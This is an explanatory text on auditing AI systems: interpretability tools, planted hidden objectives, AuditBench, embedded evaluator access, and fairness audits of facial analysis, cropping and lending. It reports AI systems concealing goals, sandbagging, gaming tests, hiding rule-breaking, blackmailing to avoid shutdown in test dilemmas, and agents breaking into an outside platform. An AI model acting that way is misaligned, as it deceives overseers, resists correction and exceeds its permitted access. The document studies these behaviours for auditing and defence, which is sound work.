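Smart Check produced one score per application, and Amsterdam's auditors could list in advance the groups they wanted to compare. A language model can answer questions, write software, give advice or carry out long tasks on a computer. Auditors still check such models for disparities between groups, but they also look for unwanted aims, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, in what researchers call an alignment audit. They usually judge the model against the developer's own account of how it should behave.

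Auditors cannot anticipate every situation in which a hidden goal might affect a model's behaviour, and the model may have learned to deny the goal when asked. Feature attribution helps little because it shows which words mattered for one answer, while a goal is a pattern across many answers. Some auditors therefore use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity.

### Reading a model's internal activity

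A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in dozens of layers. Each layer represents every token as thousands of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many activations and uses each activation for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite these activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In the usual form,

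$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $f$ says how active each feature is, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what the network learns, by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero. Suppose a model had only two activations, with values (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contained the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions could reproduce the activations with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third could do so alone with a strength of 2, so training favours using the third alone.

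Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so the label is an interpretation. A feature that is active on stories about lying may also be active when the model's output merely discusses lies.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared sparse autoencoders with three other kinds of tool that use a model's activations:

- The logit lens translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.
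- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain English.
- A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers. Adding it to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards one side.

### A model trained to conceal its objective

Researchers don't know what hidden aims, if any, a real model has, so they test these tools on models in which they have planted one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automated grader that scores answers. The planted objective was to do whatever such graders score highly, even when it doesn't help the user.

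The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. One supposed bias was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and found that it also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

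Four teams who did not know about the model's hidden objective had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its internal activity and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke the behaviour, and searched the training data. They could combine these methods by finding a feature that was active during odd behaviour, then reading the training documents on which it was most active. Those documents explicitly described the graders' biases.

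The experiment's design can't separate the effect of interpretability tools from that of access to the training data, though the result is often taken as evidence for interpretability. One team had neither, and all the others had both. A real developer's data would also be unlikely to contain documents that state a hidden aim so plainly. The experiment does show that skilled people can find a concealed objective in a few days if the company gives them enough material.

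### AuditBench

Human auditing teams are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and had an AI agent audit them. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third writes programs that pass impossible tests by including the expected answers.

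The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to show each of the 14 behaviours, using either 40,000 documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model to stop admitting the behaviour, either using only examples of unrevealing answers or also penalising revealing ones. These combinations give $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

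The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times.

The most useful tools changed how the auditor prompted the target model and did not read its activations. In text completion, the auditor gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual markers for who is speaking. In user sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the target's answer. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them, which the researchers call scaffolding.

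| Extra tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against admissions. On targets given the stronger training, these tools lowered the auditor's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

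Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but they helped with one model, which had been trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. With ordinary chat, the auditor found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

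Some tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. On the model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools produced misleading evidence. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time following these up. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might handle both problems, which could change the ranking of the tools.

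The test is easier than a real audit in two ways. Auditors know that something is wrong with every target, and they get ten guesses. A list of ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would not be very helpful to a company. Because every target has a problem, the benchmark also can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to flag a sound model.

Another limitation, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, is that they gave each model its behaviour through a short burst of extra training. Earlier work by Minder and colleagues found that such training leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. In that work, an AI agent that compared a model's activations before and after the extra training identified what the training was about much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Aims that develop gradually over months of ordinary training may leave no such trace.

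These results seem to conflict with those of Marks and colleagues, where the one team that failed could only exchange messages with the model. Much of the difference is explained by access to training data, which contained the answer in the earlier experiment but which none of the AuditBench tools let the auditor search. Together, the two studies are better evidence for giving auditors training data than for giving them sparse autoencoders.

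In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Black-box access was not enough to identify them. Methods that used the models' internal activity looked more promising but were prone to false alarms.

### What interpretability added to system cards

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a long report on tests of the model. Anthropic's cards contain some of the clearest uses of interpretability on deployed models.

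The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often wrote during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising tests, a possibility that ordinary testing can't rule out. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations associated with fake or suspicious situations and suppressed them with steering. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, although generally no more than earlier Claude models had.

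An auditor with black-box access could have read the remarks but not run this experiment. The result suggests that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's good behaviour. It's hard to say how large a part, because steering can change other things too, as the false admissions in AuditBench show.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview used interpretability to judge the model's intent. Early versions of the model had sometimes broken rules and then hidden it. Features that researchers had labelled as relating to concealment were active in these episodes, even where the model's written reasoning left its intent unclear. This made deliberate concealment a more likely explanation than clumsiness but did not prove it, since such features might also respond to the topic of concealment.

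In both cases, the researchers already had a suspicion and used the tools to check it, which is also what explanation methods did best in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The cards are the developer's own account, and outsiders can't repeat the work without access to the model's activations.

### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, partly for interpretability and partly to find attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. With this access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the chance of a harmful answer and choose the change that raises it most, while an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing such calculations on an openly available model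 and then trying the resulting inputs on the closed ones.

White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further to see whether dangerous abilities return. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability often remains, and a small amount of extra training can bring it back. This matters if the model might leak or if customers can train it themselves. An auditor who can use only the finished product may be testing the company's filters on requests and answers as well as the model. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't make up for this limited access, because language models' explanations tend not to reflect how they actually reached their decisions.

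Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of interpretability with an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Examples of even-handed answers can't show that it doesn't, because the model might treat users differently on other questions. But if a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be very unlikely to treat the two differently.

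The logic is sound, but the test would rarely be conclusive. A model that can follow a conversation will normally represent what the user has just said about themselves, so the classifier would succeed, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses that information to pander.

Companies object that deeper access could leak a model or its trade secrets, and a leaked model could be dangerous if misused. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard.

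Auditors can run their tests through an interface without receiving the model's parameters. They could also develop a test on a mock model and send it to the company to run on the real one. Such interfaces need careful design, because results that seem harmless individually can sometimes be combined to reconstruct parameters.

Auditors can have physical access by working at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

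**Legal.** Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and have to avoid conflicts of interest, and regulators can punish them if they misuse what they learn.

Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. This is a fair reply to the general worry about secrecy, but it is less convincing for the few facts that would help a competitor most, since companies often keep those from most of their staff.

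Another objection is that the tools are unproven. Google made a version of this objection in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. AuditBench partly supports it on interpretability, since its best tools worked on inputs and outputs. But those tools needed control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. AuditBench also didn't test attacks by calculation, further training of the model, or access to documents and data, so its results don't address most of the case for deeper access.

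By 2026 the argument had shifted towards when auditors get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and auditors can't learn about those from the model no matter how much access to it they have.

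### Terms for outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders work inside their offices in late 2026. Earlier terms were much tighter. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's unedited reasoning and use a version without some safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

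On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026), and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

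Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

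An early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had described three weeks earlier.

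Readers of that report know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, because METR listed what it could and could not discuss. That is much better than leaving it out without saying so, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions, which makes METR's independence more important.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on November 16. The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, which the table compares with Anthropic's.

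| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to the company's risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
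| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the records or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused and how this limited the conclusions.

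Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, this restriction covers the models the public has most reason to ask about. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

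METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors whose main job is interpretability. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that seems right. The work is useful to OpenAI but gives outsiders little they can use to hold the company accountable.

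OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but also welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. OpenAI and Anthropic can each narrow the terms of their arrangements or end them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority.

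OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Pymetrics' contract with Wilson and colleagues gave it 30 days. Such a delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, but it becomes a problem if the company fixes only the examples in the report.

### Training away a fault that auditors have found

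Anthropic has published detailed evidence on that last problem. In its 2025 tests, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals in fictional dilemmas. One scenario gave the model information that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the behaviour: safety training had accidentally encouraged it, training for other abilities had caused it, or safety training had left a gap. The paper concludes that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chat, with no cases in which the model used tools and acted on its own. In such unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from the internet, including science fiction.

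They reached this conclusion by changing the training and measuring the result, without using interpretability tools. Obermeyer and colleagues had located the bias in the health-risk score in much the same way, by training models on different targets. This method gives strong evidence about what fixes the behaviour, but not necessarily about what caused it, since several changes to training might fix a fault without addressing its cause.

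The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of generating thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and training Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI did not take the harmful option. They then tried answers that also explained the ethical reasons. Finally, they used a quite different set of conversations, in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma they face and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

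| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. In a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall result.

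Training on the test can leave auditors worse off. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 kinds of situation, and the audit covers five of them. If the developer trains the model on those five until it passes, the audit shows no misbehaviour, but the other 15 kinds remain and the auditors have lost their only sign of them. Kutasov and colleagues say that two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, received some training on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

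The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, not just the subject of the conversations. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Other kinds of broad training also helped. After the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none specifically about blackmail, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the model improved faster on the dilemmas when they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises, even though the tools were no use for the task. The benefits of the documents also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, at least in a small model and with exercises aimed at harmlessness.

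Kutasov and colleagues studied their own company's models and judged them partly by its automated audit. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also say that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Anthropic gives a similar warning about experiments in which AI agents devised fixes for ten alignment failures. The scores came from audits like Petri, which are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and the researchers didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training.

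Even the broader training did not carry over completely. After training on the constitution, a model still described its own beliefs differently from how it described Claude's. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted Claude's character, and they found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can't use the test that revealed a fault to tell how far the fix has carried over, so auditors need other tests that the developer has not trained on.

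## How audit findings change models inside firms

Few companies publish both what they changed in a model's training after finding a fault and how well each change worked. Anthropic did this for Claude after its own tests found a fault. Outsiders usually learn that a model had a problem, and sometimes that the company released a new version. They rarely learn who received the finding, what those people thought caused the problem, or which fixes they rejected. The best evidence comes from two cases in which someone publicly measured a commercial model's bias, and from interviews with staff who handle such findings.

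### From a finding to a retest

Take a made-up insurer whose model selects claims for a fraud check. An audit finds that the model wrongly flags 20% of honest claims from group B and 12% of those from group A. To put this right, people at the company have to:

1. decide how urgent the finding is, given how many customers it affects and how badly (triage)
2. work out what causes the gap (diagnosis)
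3. choose a remedy
4. test the changed model
5. decide whether to release it
6. watch how it performs on new claims

The right fix depends on what caused the problem. If the training data contained few claims from group B, the insurer can collect more. If the insurer trained the model to predict which claims staff had investigated in the past, more of the same data won't help. The model needs a new target, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues tried for the health-risk score. If many honest claims from group B score just above the cut-off, a higher cut-off would reduce wrong flags but let more fraud through. The insurer could also search for a different model, as Upstart's monitor did, or add a second system to correct the first, as Meta did under court supervision. Another option is to stop using the model.

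A retest on a small sample can make a partial fix look complete. Suppose the insurer retrains the model, and the rate of wrong flags for group B falls from 20% to 15% while group A's stays at 12%. With 200 honest claims from each group, the z-test from the pymetrics study gives 2.2 for the original gap, which is significant. It gives 0.9 for the remaining gap, which is not, so the insurer could truthfully report that it no longer finds a significant difference. With 2,000 honest claims from each group, the same remaining gap gives 2.8 and is significant.

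Findings also get lost if nobody is responsible for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes letting an AI company's auditors give a "conditional pass", which sets a deadline and makes a named manager responsible for the fix. The company would lift any restrictions only after the manager reports that the work is done and the auditors verify it. Staff could appeal against a finding. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly recommends reporting findings to the board as well as management, and requiring evidence before anyone closes a finding.

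In the first of these proposals, auditors follow up only on the fix they asked for. This keeps the follow-up quick, but it could miss damage elsewhere. For example, the gap for parents widened after Amsterdam corrected its welfare model for nationality.

### SMACTR, a procedure for internal audits

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a full procedure for auditing a product before launch. The procedure, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees audits the product against the company's own published AI principles.

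| Stage | Main documents | Who produces them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | Auditors, using the product team's requirements and statement of principles |
| Mapping | Maps of the system and the people involved, interview notes, first list of possible failures | Auditors, with help from product and engineering staff |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required records; model cards and datasheets | Auditors write the checklist, and the product team supplies the rest |
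| Testing | Test results, chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity | Auditors |
| Reflection | Remediation plan; development history and summary report | Auditors and engineers write the plan together, and auditors write the report |

A model card describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet describes a dataset in a similar way, including how the data was collected.

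Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented company that wants photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. In the scoping stage, the auditors expect little harm beyond annoyed or excluded customers. While mapping the system, they realise it may fail people with autism and people from cultures where people don't smile for photographs. The datasheet they collect shows that only about 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46. Their tests confirm that the model works less well for groups with few examples. In the reflection stage, they and the engineers might agree to retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

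The last of these changes does not alter the model, and it protects customers even if the retraining works badly. A team that looked only at error rates might not have thought of it.

Raji and colleagues let auditors delay their review until the product team hands over the required records, but do not let them veto the launch. Leadership reviews the remediation plan and decides whether to launch. Raji and colleagues' other example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. They say the company might stall or cancel that project because an error could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

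Raji and colleagues do not say how small a gap between groups must be before a product can launch. Engineers will ask, and without an agreed number the answer may depend on how close the launch date is. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Both of their examples are invented, so the paper shows how the procedure should work but not whether companies act on the results.

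### Facial analysis: the same test before and after

The best way to measure an audit's effect is to repeat the test later and include companies that the first audit left out. Raji and Joy Buolamwini did this for *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini's 2018 study with Timnit Gebru of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned people and of men and women. It tested services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii with only black-box access. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

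In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the *Gender Shades* photographs through the three companies' services again in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
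| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three audited companies had all released new versions, which made fewer mistakes both overall and on darker-skinned women. The paper gives the improvement for darker-skinned women as 17.7% to 30.4%, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, Microsoft's error rate for this group fell by 93% and IBM's by about half. Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but their results for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the audited companies a year earlier.

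This is unusually good evidence that a public audit can change a product, though it is not proof. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably at least hastened the work. IBM released its update after 66 days, and the other two audited companies released theirs after about 190.

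### The tested problem or the general one

The companies may have tuned their software to faces very like those in the test photographs. They could not simply have trained it on the photographs themselves, because the researchers had not shared them, but *Gender Shades* contained enough information for a company to rebuild the collection. To rule out such tuning, somebody would have had to test the software on a different, equally balanced set of faces.

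A fix for gender classification also does not necessarily carry over to other uses of facial analysis. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. These errors are more serious than misclassified gender, since police may arrest someone because of a false match. The study covered most of the industry and found that racial disparities persisted a year after the three audited companies had greatly reduced the errors that *Gender Shades* measured. It doesn't show whether those three companies had neglected face matching.

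The companies said that more varied training data had improved their results. This is plausible, but outsiders could not check what data they had added. IBM also tried to address the lack of varied data by building a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs, but the people in the photographs had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

A company's own error figures can differ widely from those of an outside test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women for its new version, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had used its own version of the test and counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Suppose software mislabels 170 of 1,000 faces, or 17%. If 250 answers fall below the confidence threshold and 145 of those are wrong, 25 errors remain among 750 faces, or 3.3%. Both figures can be correct,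 but the lower one applies only to customers who discard answers below the same threshold.

The repeat audit has a milder form of the same weakness. It left out photographs in which the software found no face, so a company could have lowered its measured error by making its software report no face in difficult photographs.

These audits test whether facial recognition software works equally well across groups, not whether anyone should use it. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it. The error rates that *Gender Shades* reported for IBM and Microsoft were out of date by then, but civil rights groups had been citing the study in their campaigns.

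### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter removed a model instead of retraining it. The company had used the model since 2018 to crop large photographs for display. Trained on eye-tracking data, the model predicted how much attention each point in a picture would attract, and Twitter centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crops seemed to favour white faces over Black ones.

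In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested the company's cropping model on its behalf, using photographs of celebrities. They joined a random picture from one group to a random picture from another, recorded which person the model chose, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the model's choices differed from an even split by 8 points in favour of women over men and 4 points in favour of white people over Black people. If the model chose women 58% of the time and men 42%, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is $0.42/0.58 = 0.72$. For race it is $0.46/0.54 = 0.85$. The gap between white women and Black men was larger than the average for race, with the model choosing white women 63.5% of the time, a ratio of 0.57.

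Yee and colleagues found that the software amplified small differences in score because it always chose the highest-scoring point, a rule known as argmax. If one person in a photograph scores 0.51 and another 0.49, argmax picks the first person every time, so a thousand users who post the photograph all see the same crop. If the software instead chose at random in proportion to the scores, about 490 of them would see the second person.

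Yee and colleagues did not establish why the scores differed. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joined to another, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, but the preference for women remained. The model may therefore have been responding to contrast, since most of the pictures had dark backgrounds that made light skin stand out. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and they did not examine whether the eye-movement records were biased.

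An explanation did help with a related complaint, that the tool cropped pictures of women to their bodies. The crop missed the head in about 3 of every 100 pictures for each sex. The map of scores showed that in these pictures the model had usually given its highest score to a number on a sports shirt or to a badge. Outside researchers later tested cropping tools from Twitter, Google and Apple for the same fault in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, using full-length photographs taken in front of backdrops covered in logos. These backdrops make the test harder, because text and logos seem to cause the fault.

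Yee and colleagues compared several remedies:

- Choosing the crop at random in proportion to the scores would reduce the bias but make crops unpredictable.
- Averaging the highest-scoring points could centre the crop on the empty space between two people.
- Letting users pick from a few suggested points would give them some control but also more work.
- Showing the whole picture would need no model, though very long or wide pictures would appear small.

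"Image Cropping on Twitter" recommended replacing Twitter's automatic cropping tool with something that gave users more control, because even a model that chose each group equally often could still produce demeaning crops. Twitter agreed that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people", and in May 2021 its iPhone and Android apps began showing photographs of standard proportions in full.

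The complaints started the process that led to the removal, and this analysis mainly gave Twitter reasons not to settle for an adjusted model. Twitter had promised in October 2020 to rely less on the algorithm, before Yee and colleagues collected their photographs in November.

Withdrawing a model has two practical advantages over retraining it. A company can do it without knowing the cause of a bias, which Twitter never established, and outsiders can see that it has happened. But Twitter could display photographs without its model, whereas a lender that stops using a biased credit model still has to decide who gets a loan.

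### Who decides inside a lender

For decades, US lenders have tested their models for discrimination. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this testing. Every interviewee who worked at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team dedicated to it. Lenders usually triage their models first, then most thoroughly test those that directly affect who gets credit or at what price.

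If the team finds a disparity, it searches for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees said their firms did this by dropping one input at a time and retraining the model. With 30 inputs, this produces 30 alternatives out of more than a billion possible combinations of inputs. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best.

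The fairness team can only advise. According to one engineer, an executive may decide that an alternative isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Much of the argument is over how much performance to give up, as it was between Upstart and its monitor. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.50. That is a loss of 2%, yet the same interviewee said lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5% to 5% in use before retraining them. This inconsistency is hard to defend on business grounds, since a lost dollar is worth the same whatever caused the loss.

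Legal caution also makes failed models harder to diagnose. Using race to build a credit model could count as intentional discrimination, so many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build models. Some also withhold the test results from them. If a model failed, one engineer said, its builders "would just be told to change the model". They had to guess what was wrong, submit a new version and wait for the next result.

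As a compromise, one lender gives its modellers an automatic tool that reports the size of a disparity without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer a good deal about the hidden data from how the results changed. Other lenders now let the same team build a model and then test it for disparities as a separate step.

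Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated them more than the risk of lawsuits did. Examiners can visit lenders without waiting for a complaint and can order them to correct weaknesses. One lawyer said a lender documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. This pressure also narrows testing. According to one engineer, firms test mostly for race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups.

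Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the federal regulator removed the disparate impact rule in July 2026. If the interviewees are right that regulation drives lenders to search for less discriminatory models, some lenders will now put less effort into that search.

### Deadlines, ownership and suppliers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or oversee AI at companies. Studies before 2023 mostly found that a few individuals tested for fairness on their own initiative, often after a public scandal. Many later studies found established procedures and specialist staff. But more than 120 of the 161 reported that companies gave this work a low priority.

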